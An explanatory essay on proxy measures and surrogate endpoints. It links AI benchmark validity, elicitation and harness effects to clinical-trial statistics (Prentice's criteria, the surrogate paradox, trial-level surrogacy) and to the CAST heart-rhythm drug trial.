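# When indirect measures can stand in for direct tests of AI capability

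## What a proxy measure is and when direct measurement is impossible

A proxy measure is a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure the one they care about, or cannot do so in time. Cardiologists have tracked heart rhythm to estimate survival, ecologists have mapped old forest to estimate how many owls lived in it, and AI developers publish test scores for customers and regulators who want to know what a system can do. Proxies are often unavoidable, but they are risky because an investigator can measure one precisely and still be wrong about what it stands for.

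The *target* is the quantity that someone wants to know, and the *proxy* is the quantity they measure in its place. The *link* is the relation between the two that the substitution depends on. Most disputes about proxies are about the link.

A mercury thermometer has all three parts. The target is how hot something is, the proxy is the length of a column of mercury, and the link is that mercury expands as it warms. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses this example to show how people come to trust an indirect measure. People trusted the column, though it looks nothing like heat, because it rose when objects felt hotter to the touch, different observers agreed on the reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same mark. The thermometer had already replaced touch as the standard by the time physicists explained the expansion with a theory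 of moving particles. Few proxies in use today have that much support.

### Four obstacles to direct measurement

Some things we want to measure are hidden. An owl can stay silent throughout a survey, so a count of the owls that surveyors hear underestimates how many live there. An attribute such as anxiety or mathematical skill is more thoroughly hidden, because an observer can't see it anywhere.

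Other targets take too long to measure. Ten-year survival after a treatment takes ten years to observe, and patients who need a decision this year cannot wait. Some targets are too dangerous to test directly. Nobody can responsibly let a novice build a working weapon to find out whether the novice is able to. Sometimes the target does not exist yet, as when a company must decide whether to pay for a larger AI model before it has one to test.

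How well researchers can check the link between a proxy and its target depends on why they can't measure the target directly. The usual check is a calibration study, in which they measure both on the same cases and estimate how closely the two are related. When the target takes a long time to observe, this check comes late. When the target is hidden, as with an animal that is hard to spot, a team can survey a few plots intensively and compare the results with the proxy. Checking a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet has to wait until the developer has spent the money to train it. If the target is dangerous to test, a direct check may never be possible, and researchers have to rely on milder tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Several of these obstacles can apply at once. For example, the help that a future AI model might give a would-be attacker is hidden and dangerous to test,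 and the model doesn't exist yet.

### Why AI capability is a hidden quantity

No instrument can measure an AI system's capability directly. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to psychological testing, where researchers infer traits such as intelligence from answers to test items. For AI, the indirect indicators include benchmark results and records of resource use. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models.

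Capability is hard to measure directly because of what "can" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (their scare quotes). They identify the model with its architecture and trained parameters, and count the prompt, sampling method and surrounding software as background conditions. On this account, a capability claim is about what would happen in suitable conditions, but a test records only what happened with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget. Success is fairly direct evidence that the model can do the task, while failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the conditions may have been at fault.

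*Elicitation* means the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to try to bring out what a model can do. Its effects can be large, and they vary between benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models with far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from the customary 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average, give or take 11, on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, the gain was similar, at 11.9 points. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and the medical benchmark HealthBench, extra tokens added about 0.3 points. Testers therefore cannot apply a standard correction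 for a small token budget.

Feedback also affected scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam. When models were told whether each answer was right, scores rose 25.2 points from the first submission to the best level reached, compared with 9.3 points when they were not told. A user without an answer key would see a gain closer to 9.3 points.

Test results also depend on the software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, which passes the task to the model, runs its tools and controls what it sees next. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. For Claude Opus 4.7 at the harder of two levels, the best and worst scaffolds were 14 points apart when technical failures counted as wrong answers, and 28 points apart when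 runs affected by a known software defect were left out. One scaffold had a different set of tools from the other two, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole gap. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, but the data did not support this.

The gaps were larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's private reasoning between moves and summarised old history instead of deleting it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported an effect in the same direction for a newer model. Its best score was 62.7% in the foundation's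 standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. In the standard harness, the model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum.

ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to answer separate questions: how models compare through the same minimal interface, and how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. That seems better than choosing one figure as the model's real capability. The 99.9% score is the better evidence that Astra can solve these games, but it is poor evidence that Astra is better than a model tested under the other harness.

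*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model, is a proxy that involves no test at all. A developer can calculate it before the model exists, which is impossible with a benchmark score. However, inferring capability from compute takes more steps than inferring it from a test result. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that more compute tends to improve performance, but that regularities of this sort typically hold only within closely related settings. Nguyen also describes AI ability as "jagged", meaning that a system may solve research-level mathematics and still answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The size of a training run doesn't show which tasks a system will fail.

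### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists faced the problem of studying things they could not measure directly long before AI researchers did, and two of their terms apply here. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a test score predicts a later or outside outcome. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who has no interest in workers' skill with blocks but may find that a block test predicts an outcome the employer cares about. To check, the employer gives the test, waits, measures the outcome and computes a correlation, without needing a theory of what the test measures.

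*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. The question arises when there is no outcome that everyone would accept as the attribute itself, so the tester, in Cronbach and Meehl's words, "must use indirect measures". They give the example of an imaginary test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, that correlation is all the evidence needed. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, it might instead measure academic ambition. No single correlation can settle this, so the psychologist needs to show that X correlates with other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of tenseness, and does not correlate with signs of ambition.

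*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) gives a small example of predictive validity in AI. The researchers tested eight specific capabilities in programs that classify the sentiment of a text, then fitted a linear model to see whether the results helped predict accuracy on texts from other domains. The results did help, especially for domains further from the original one, although higher scores on some capabilities were associated with lower accuracy. The systems are old and the task is narrow, but the method is still the right one because the researchers also measured the accuracy they were trying to predict.

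The standard example for construct validity is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic presented its Claude Opus 4.5 model's GPQA score of 87% as a measure of "graduate level reasoning", and other developers have used the benchmark in the same way. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel sets out three claims that people might base on that score: that the model reasons at graduate level, that it can write a research paper, and that it can help with high-school homework. She doubts the claim about reasoning because the questions cover only three subjects and answering a multiple-choice question does not necessarily involve reasoning. Much weaker evidence would be enough to support the homework claim.

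*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what testers measured. High marks on International Mathematical Olympiad problems lend reasonable support to the claim that a system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but little to the claim that it has reached human-expert mathematical reasoning. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) warns that people now treat benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without sufficient evidence that the relationship holds.

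### Four uses of a proxy

The link between a proxy and the capability it stands in for can be strong enough for one decision but too weak to be useful for another.

*Ranking* cases is relatively easy for a proxy. It has to put them in the right order, but every score can be too low as long as the error is about the same for all of them. Ndzomga (2026), whose results Starace summarises, compared 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that the order of the results stayed stable while predictions of the absolute scores got worse. But *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic AI evaluations, cites evidence that settings as minor as the random seed can reorder the top models. Both findings can hold if the order is unstable only among models with similar scores.

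Ranking models also requires testing them under the same conditions. After Astra's release, a widely repeated comparison gave its score as 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's as 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected TNW's earlier coverage, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra still ranks first, but its lead is 55 points rather than 92.

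*Screening* means using a proxy only to decide which cases get a closer look. False alarms only create some extra work, so a screen can be useful even if it produces many of them. Misses, where the proxy value is low but the target value is high, are the serious errors. Suppose a laboratory used a quick test with a small token budget to pick out the models that need more extensive testing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher performance at large budgets and that tests with fixed budgets can increasingly understate what they can do. This screen could therefore miss more models with each generation.

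*Estimating* a size, or deciding whether a case has crossed a threshold, requires knowing the scale of the link as well as its direction. If a regulator set a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would fall below it in one harness and above it in the other. That threshold is hypothetical, but Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

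*Tracking change* after an intervention is the hardest use of a proxy, because the proxy has to change when the target does, and for the same reason. Thermometers are excellent at ranking feverish and healthy children, but a child without a fever can raise the reading by holding the thermometer against a lamp. A strong correlation across cases without an intervention does not show what happens after one. Medical statisticians have developed formal criteria for when a laboratory value can stand in for survival in judging a drug's effect.

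### Goodhart's law

Offering an incentive is also an intervention. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a goal. This happens because a score has causes other than what it is meant to measure, and people who are rewarded for the score will change whichever cause is easiest to change.

Suppose that a test score is the sum of two independent parts, ability *A* and everything else *B*, where *B* might be familiarity with the format of the questions. The correlation between score and ability is then

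√( var(*A*) / (var(*A*) + var(*B*)) ).

If *A* and *B* vary equally, the correlation between score and ability is √(1/2), or about 0.71, which makes the score a respectable proxy. If a prize is then attached to the score, and some candidates drill the format hard while others do not, the variance of *B* might triple. The correlation would fall to √(1/4), or 0.5, with no change in anyone's ability. If all the candidates had drilled equally, their ranking would have stayed the same, but every score would overstate ability.

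The incentive is present in AI because developers use benchmarks to steer training. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if a benchmark does not capture the capability developers want, further training may become "teaching to the test". They also give a reason to think the law is not inevitable. When a new training method improves results on several benchmarks at once, it tends to improve performance on new, real-world tasks as well. This fits the mechanism, because drilling for one test is easy, but the easiest way to raise scores on a broad enough set of tests may be to get better at the work.

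### Five questions for any proxy

The same five questions apply to a heart drug, a forest survey and an AI benchmark.

1. **What was the target?** "Graduate-level reasoning" and "help with homework" are different targets, even if one score is on offer for both.
2. **What was the obstacle?** A slow target will eventually allow a check on the proxy. A dangerous one may not.
3. **What link did people claim, and for which use?** A claim that a proxy ranks cases correctly is much weaker than a claim that it will register the effect of an intervention.
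4. **How did anyone test the link?** The best answer is a calibration study on cases like the ones at issue. Sometimes the answer is that the link seemed obvious.
5. **What was the outcome?** In the older cases the target eventually came into view and the proxy turned out to be right or wrong. For several of the AI proxies, nobody knows yet.

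## The statistical conditions for substituting one measure for another

A proxy can correlate strongly with its target and still mislead anyone who uses it to judge a treatment. The table shows why, using eight made-up patients. Each row has two patients who began in the same state of health, only one of whom took a drug.

| Health at the start | Untreated: proxy score | Untreated: years lived | Treated: proxy score | Treated: years lived |
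|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Fair | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Good | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Very good | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Across all eight patients, the correlation between the score and years lived is 0.91, so a doctor could use the score to predict which of them would live longest. But the drug raised the score by 2 points without adding any time to anyone's life. Among the untreated patients, each extra point goes with an extra year of life, so a company that judged the drug by the score would wrongly expect it to have added two years to the life of each of the four treated patients.

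The correlation comes from health at the start, which affects both the score and survival. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a pair of equations in which the mismatch is worse. Let *A* be 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, let *X* be 1 for the half of the population with some favourable trait, and let

*S* = *A* + α*X* + noise,  *Y* = −*A* + α*X* + noise,

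where *S* is the proxy and *Y* the outcome. With treatment assigned by coin toss and noise of variance 1, the correlation between *S* and *Y* is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5). At α = 10 that is 0.94, and it approaches 1 as α grows. The treatment still raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1 on average. A higher correlation here means only that the trait matters more.

### Prentice's conditions

In medical trials, a measure that replaces an outcome such as survival is called a *surrogate endpoint*. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Prentice considered also requiring information about the size of the effect, but thought a criterion based only on its existence would be much easier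 to apply.

To make the definition usable, Prentice turned it into conditions on the data. He wrote them for the rate at which patients die at each moment, given the history of the proxy so far. For an outcome that researchers measure once, with *Z* for the treatment and *f* for a probability distribution, the two main conditions are:

- *f*(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*Y* | *S*). Among people with the same proxy value, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they had.
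- *f*(*Y* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*Y*). The proxy carries some information about the outcome.

Later lists of conditions, such as the one in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, usually add that the treatment must affect both the proxy and the outcome. Prentice also had to exclude cases in which a treatment changes the proxy but the effects of those changes on average risk exactly cancel out.

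The independence condition does most of the work. The distribution of outcomes under a treatment is always an average over proxy values:

*f*(*Y* | *Z*) = Σₛ *f*(*Y* | *S* = *s*, *Z*) · *f*(*S* = *s* | *Z*).

If the condition holds, *Z* drops out of the first factor, and the treatment can change the outcome only by changing the distribution of the proxy. The made-up drug fails this condition because, of the two patients with a score of 6, the untreated one lived six years and the treated one lived four.

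The condition is demanding, as Prentice's own example shows. Trials of breast-cancer screening take many years if they wait for deaths, so researchers might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. "Advanced" would have to cover enough cancers that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from the disease. It would also have to be narrow enough that, among women with the diagnosis, screened and unscreened women faced the same risk. Widening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

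A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Prentice expected blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in comparisons of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Similarly, smoking histories might be used to judge a programme that teaches people not to smoke, but not a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers.

The conditions have had more influence as concepts than as tests. A trial can refute the independence condition by finding a difference between treated and untreated patients with the same proxy value, but finding no difference may only mean that the trial had too few patients. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the conditions fully match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary.

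### The proportion of the effect explained

Few proxies capture all of a treatment's effect, so it is natural to ask how much they capture. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, trace the best-known answer, the *proportion explained*, to Freedman and colleagues in 1992. The calculation compares the treatment's total effect on the outcome with the effect that remains after adjusting for the proxy:

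proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / total effect).

If a drug adds ten months of life, and treated patients live two months longer than untreated patients with the same proxy value, the proxy accounts for 1 − 2/10, or 80%, of the drug's effect.

Despite its name, this quantity isn't a proportion, because it can exceed 100%. Suppose the drug in the table had given every treated patient an extra half-year of life. The total effect would be 0.5 years, but treated patients would still live 1.5 years less than untreated patients with the same score. The formula gives 1 − (−1.5/0.5) = 4, which would mean the score explains 400% of the effect. For the original table, where the total effect is zero, the formula is undefined.

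The ratio is also unstable when the total effect is small or uncertain. If a trial estimates a total effect of 4 months, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 7.9, and we hold the adjusted effect at 1 month for simplicity, the proportion explained ranges from −900% to 87% across that interval. People most want surrogates when trials of the real outcome are slow and expensive, which is also when the total effect tends to be hardest to estimate precisely.

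Adjusting for a proxy can also introduce bias. In the table, the treated patient with a score of 6 began in fair health, while the untreated patient with the same score began in good health. Comparing them makes the drug appear to shorten life by two years, although it had no effect on survival. Randomisation balanced the two groups as a whole, but selecting patients with equal scores undid that balance. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the general point that adjusting for a proxy is not equivalent to holding it fixed in an experiment. The same problem affects tests of Prentice's independence condition. Modern causal methods can estimate the share of an effect that passes through a proxy, but Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) note in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that these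 methods rely on assumptions nobody can test.

### The surrogate paradox

The drug in the table had no effect on survival. A treatment can also improve a proxy associated with better outcomes and yet make the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the *surrogate paradox*. The standard example is a group of heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths. The paper showed that the paradox can arise even when the treatment raises the proxy, the proxy has a positive causal effect on the outcome, and the proxy satisfies the formal criteria then in use.

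A treatment can raise a proxy that improves the outcome and still make the outcome worse. Suppose the treatment raises the proxy by *a*, each unit of the proxy raises the outcome by *b*, and the treatment also changes the outcome by *c* through other routes. Its total effect is *ab* + *c*, which is negative whenever *c* is below −*ab*, even if *a* and *b* are positive. For example, if a drug saves three lives per thousand patients through its effect on blood pressure but causes five deaths per thousand through its effect on the liver, the net result is two more deaths per thousand.

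A cause that the proxy and the outcome share can produce the paradox with no direct harm at all. Suppose robust patients have high scores and long lives, but raising the score is itself harmful:

*S* = *aZ* + *U* + noise,  *Y* = −*S* + 3*U* + noise,

where *U* is robustness and both *U* and the noise in *S* have variance 1. Within either treatment group, the variance of *S* is 2 and its covariance with *Y* is −2 + 3 = 1. An analyst would see each extra point of *S* going with an extra half-year of life, although adding a point costs a patient a whole year. Randomising the treatment doesn't help, because nobody has randomised the proxy. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) credits Chen and colleagues with demonstrating this for randomised trials.

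The paradox can also arise when the treatment raises the proxy mainly in people harmed by the increase. Suppose an extra point on the proxy adds two years of life for 60% of patients and takes away one year for the other 40%. On average, a point adds 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 years. If everyone takes a drug that raises the proxy by one point, but only in the 40%, the average proxy rises by 0.4 points and average survival falls by 0.4 years, even though the drug affects survival only through the proxy.

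*Novel Criteria* accordingly requires the proxy's average effect on the outcome to exceed a threshold, not just to be positive. For a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, a large average effect limits how many people the proxy can harm. If raising the proxy saves 90 more people in every 100 than it kills, it can kill at most 5, so a treatment that happens to raise the proxy only in people harmed by the increase can reach very few people.

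VanderWeele's *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013), as summarised in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, turns these mechanisms into questions to ask before trusting a surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly? Might a common cause explain the association between surrogate and outcome? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome? If the answer to each is "probably not", there is more reason to trust the surrogate. Answering these questions requires judgement about how the treatment works, and a high correlation in a dataset is not enough.

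### Evidence from many trials

Researchers who cannot establish how a treatment works can still check whether past treatments that improved a proxy usually improved the outcome by a corresponding amount. A proxy has *trial-level surrogacy* if, across many interventions, the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the outcome. Prentice sought *unit-level surrogacy*, which means that within one trial the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy.

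The statisticians Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs did much to develop the trial-level approach, beginning with *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (1998). An analyst collects many randomised trials and estimates two effects in each, one on the proxy (*sᵢ*) and one on the outcome (*yᵢ*). The analyst then fits a line through the pairs:

*yᵢ* = *m* + *k sᵢ* + error.

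The trial-level *R*² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. An *R*² of 1 means the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and an *R*² of 0 means it is useless for linear prediction.

Breast cancer trials gave a different result. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if a pathologist then finds no invasive tumour in the removed tissue, doctors call this a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which patients with this response had a 56% lower rate of relapse and similar events than those without it. Yet the trial-level *R*² was 0.03, with an interval from 0 to 0.25. The response was a good sign for an individual patient, but a drug that produced more such responses did not predictably produce better long-term results.

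Critics objected that 12 trials are few and that they compared very different treatments. Both points are fair, but they make the *R*² uncertain, and a strong association among patients can't replace the missing evidence across trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest several explanations for the mismatch, and think the most important is probably that doctors react to the proxy. If patients without a complete response receive more aggressive treatment after surgery, and that treatment works, patients given the worse of two initial drugs may survive as well as those given the better one.

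Time to relapse or death was a much better proxy for survival after surgery in HER2-positive breast cancer, a subtype with its own targeted drugs. Across 8 trials with 21,480 patients, the trial-level *R*² was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1) after the analysts left out one outlying trial. The proxy also gives results years sooner, since it takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die.

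Even a good *R*² does not determine how much the proxy must improve to predict a benefit. The *surrogate threshold effect*, a term from Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), is the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a benefit on the outcome with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose past trials imply that each month of delayed relapse adds half a month of life, with a prediction error of up to 2 months either way. A drug that delays relapse by 3 months might still shorten life, since 1.5 − 2 is negative. The threshold is 4 months, where the predicted gain equals the maximum error. If the link is weak, the threshold can be higher than any drug is likely to reach.

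### The surrogate index

A single proxy may miss part of an intervention's effect. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several short-term proxies into one estimate of a long-term outcome. The index weights the proxies by how well they predict that outcome, whereas factor analysis combines measures according to how they vary together.

The method uses two datasets. In the first, often a set of historical records, researchers have the proxies *S*, background characteristics *X* and the long-term outcome *Y*. They use it to estimate

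*h*(*S*, *X*) = the average of *Y* among people with those values.

The second dataset comes from an experiment that has not run long enough for *Y* to be observed. Researchers calculate *h* for every participant and estimate the long-term effect as the treated group's average *h* minus the control group's. If records showed that each extra point on a school test was associated with £200 more in annual earnings, and a teaching programme raised scores by 5 points, the estimated effect would be £1,000 a year.

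That figure is right only under three strong assumptions. The treated and control groups must be comparable, which randomisation ensures. The relation between the proxies and earnings must be the same in the experiment as in the records. And the proxies must together satisfy Prentice's independence condition, so that the programme affects earnings only through them. Adding proxies makes this last assumption more plausible, because each may capture another way the programme affects earnings, but doesn't guarantee it. If the teachers had only drilled pupils in the format of the test, scores would rise without the skills that usually went with them, and the £1,000 gain would not be real.

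Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, find the same difficulty when the index is the output of an AI model. In their example, a model learns from untreated patients to predict heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors record each patient before and after a treatment and compare the two predictions. This works only if the recording reflects all of the treatment's effect on the risk of heart failure, so an accurate model is not enough. Researchers can't test this assumption without outcomes for treated patients. Dean and colleagues propose collecting outcomes for a few treated patients and using them to correct the bias.

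Stijven and Gilbert instead treat an estimated index as a candidate surrogate and check its trial-level surrogacy across several trials, using antibody measurements from COVID-19 vaccine trials as an example. This loses some of the method's speed, because researchers must first wait for the outcomes of the earlier trials, but it replaces an assumption about mechanism with evidence of how well the index predicted those outcomes.

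### Skipping the live test of an AI product

When a company changes a prompt or swaps one language model for another in a product, it can test the new version with an offline evaluation or an A/B test. In an offline evaluation, the new version attempts a set of tasks, and often a second model judges the results. An A/B test randomly assigns live users to the old or new version. In the Spotify paper *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a team can rely on the evaluation and skip the A/B test.

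Schultzberg argues that teams need to know whether changes in an evaluation's score predict changes in what users do, and that the usual validation checks don't show this. Those checks test whether the evaluation's judge agrees with human raters, or whether the evaluation ranks different models in the order people would. In Schultzberg's approach, each product change plays the role of a clinical trial.

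Schultzberg proves that neither unit-level nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other by constructing a case of each without the other. In the first case, every change affects users only through the proxy and raises it by either 1 or 2 units. The proxy benefits users in a random half of changes and harms them in the other half, with the strength adjusted so that the final effect is always +1 or −1. Prentice's conditions hold in every experiment, but the size of the proxy effect predicts whether users gain no better than chance. In the second case, each change adds the same amount to the proxy and to the outcome, with separate random noise for each user. The two effects match perfectly across changes, but Prentice's independence condition fails within an experiment: each user's proxy is a noisy reading, so knowing which version the user had still improves a prediction of the outcome.

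Measurement noise can hide a useful link. Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. The evaluation checks whether its replies resolve sampled tickets, and the live outcome is whether customers' problems stay resolved for seven days without help from a human. Across past changes, the true evaluation effects have a variance of 4 and the noise in measuring them adds 1, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the live effects the true variance and the noise are both 0.09, which gives a reliability of 0.5. If the true *R*² is 0.6, the team will observe about

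0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that relied on the uncorrected *R*² of 0.24 might abandon a good evaluation. Subtracting the known noise variances before calculating *R*² removed most of the bias in simulations with 200 past changes, but this correction assumes that the two measurements have unrelated errors. When Schultzberg gave the errors a correlation of 0.5, as might happen if a team scored the same user sessions twice, the corrected *R*² averaged 0.98, although the true value was 0.60.

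Biased judging is a different problem, and more data won't fix it, because a larger task set makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. In Schultzberg's example, the judging model is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer when it comes from the new version, perhaps because of its style. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

Schultzberg uses the corrected link to derive a rule with two surrogate threshold effects, one for shipping a change and one for dropping it. If the team accepts a 10% risk of being wrong about the direction of the live effect, it ships changes that raise the evaluation score by at least 2.94 points, drops those that lower it by at least 3.02, and sends the rest to an A/B test. About 14% of changes ship and 6% are dropped, so the rule avoids only a fifth of the live tests, even with a true *R*² of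 0.6.

Schultzberg also tried the rule on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a website that tested rival headlines on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected *R*² was 0.023. This weak link is unsurprising, since a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. To skip a live test under the rule, a change would have had to improve the rating by 134 points on a 100-point scale. All 183 changes therefore needed a live test, which was the right result for such a poor proxy.

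### Checking the link after decisions depend on it

Once a team adopts such a rule, it runs A/B tests only on middling changes and no longer learns how the changes it ships or drops based on the proxy alone turn out. If large gains on the evaluation stop producing gains for users, the remaining A/B tests may look much as they did before. Goodhart's law makes this failure likely once the team uses the evaluation score to decide what ships.

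Schultzberg's remedy is to still run A/B tests on a random fraction of the changes that the rule would ship. The sample should be random because a team that tested only suspicious changes would misjudge the rest.

Schultzberg simulated a pipeline in which large evaluation gains began to harm users partway through. Without audits, the pipeline kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them either failed to help users or harmed them, though the pipeline was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. A monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When 40% of shipped changes were audited, the monitor detected it in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. Auditing that many changes gives up a good part of the saving, though the audited changes can ship while the test runs on a small share of users.

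### Whether the next intervention resembles past ones

Every trial-level method assumes that the next intervention comes from the same population as those already studied. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper, and the audit simulation shows what can happen when new changes stop following the old relationship. For their vaccine data, Stijven and Gilbert define the population as all the large COVID-19 vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021. They admit that this definition is vague, and warn that a surrogate that works in that population may not work for a vaccine with a different mechanism or against new variants.

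The link can also weaken without any new kind of treatment. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level *R*² of 0.98 between delayed progression and survival, from 10 trials conducted when patients had few options after their first treatment failed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Effective later treatments may have weakened the link, because survival then depended more on what happened after the proxy was measured.

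Defining the population too broadly creates a different error. Schultzberg gives the example of two classes of product change, such as prompt edits and model swaps. Within each class, the evaluation effect has no relation to the live effect, so *R*² is 0. But one class averages high on both effects and the other averages low on both, so pooling them gives an *R*² of 0.81. The pooled figure reflects the gap between the classes and doesn't help a team choose between two prompt edits. Schultzberg considers it an extreme case of this mistake to validate a benchmark across very different models, as is common, and then use it to judge small changes to one product.

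## Drugs judged by heart rhythm and by animal survival

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start too early, in the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that these beats helped predict which patients would die, but they had no good trial evidence on how suppressing the beats with drugs affected survival. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes the beats as a risk factor for cardiac death that doctors often treated with rhythm-steadying drugs. The target was survival, which is slow to measure because most patients live through any given year. The extra beats were a faster proxy, since a heartbeat recording can show within days whether a drug has suppressed them.

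Doctors had a plausible account of how extra heartbeats could kill. A heart attack leaves a scar, and electrical signals cross scarred muscle slowly and unevenly. An extra beat at the wrong moment can set a signal circling around the scar, after which the heart may quiver instead of pumping. If so, removing the extra beats should prevent some sudden deaths. Another possibility was that severe heart damage caused both the extra beats and the deaths. Researchers had some evidence against this, because extra beats still predicted death after adjusting for how weakly the heart pumped, but pumping strength is only one measure of damage.

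According to Wiki Journal Club, researchers in the 1970s and 1980s tested whether suppressing the beats helped patients, but their studies were too small to be conclusive. At the death rates found later, a trial with 100 patients in each arm would have had about eight deaths on the drugs and three or four on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

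The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a much larger trial, known as CAST, in June 1987. It tested the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients could enter if they had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour.

Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, explains that before randomisation, all these patients went through an open period in which doctors adjusted the treatment and looked for patients who responded. The investigators then randomised only the patients whose extra beats the drug had suppressed, to either the active drug or a placebo.

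This design suited the hypothesis that suppression prevents death. Patients whose extra beats persisted on the drug could not have shown whether it does, so including them would only have diluted the result. The design also favoured the drugs, because anyone who died or deteriorated during the open period never entered the comparison.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results and was surprised to find 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, against 22 among 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. Echt and colleagues later published the final count, after an average of ten months:

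| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

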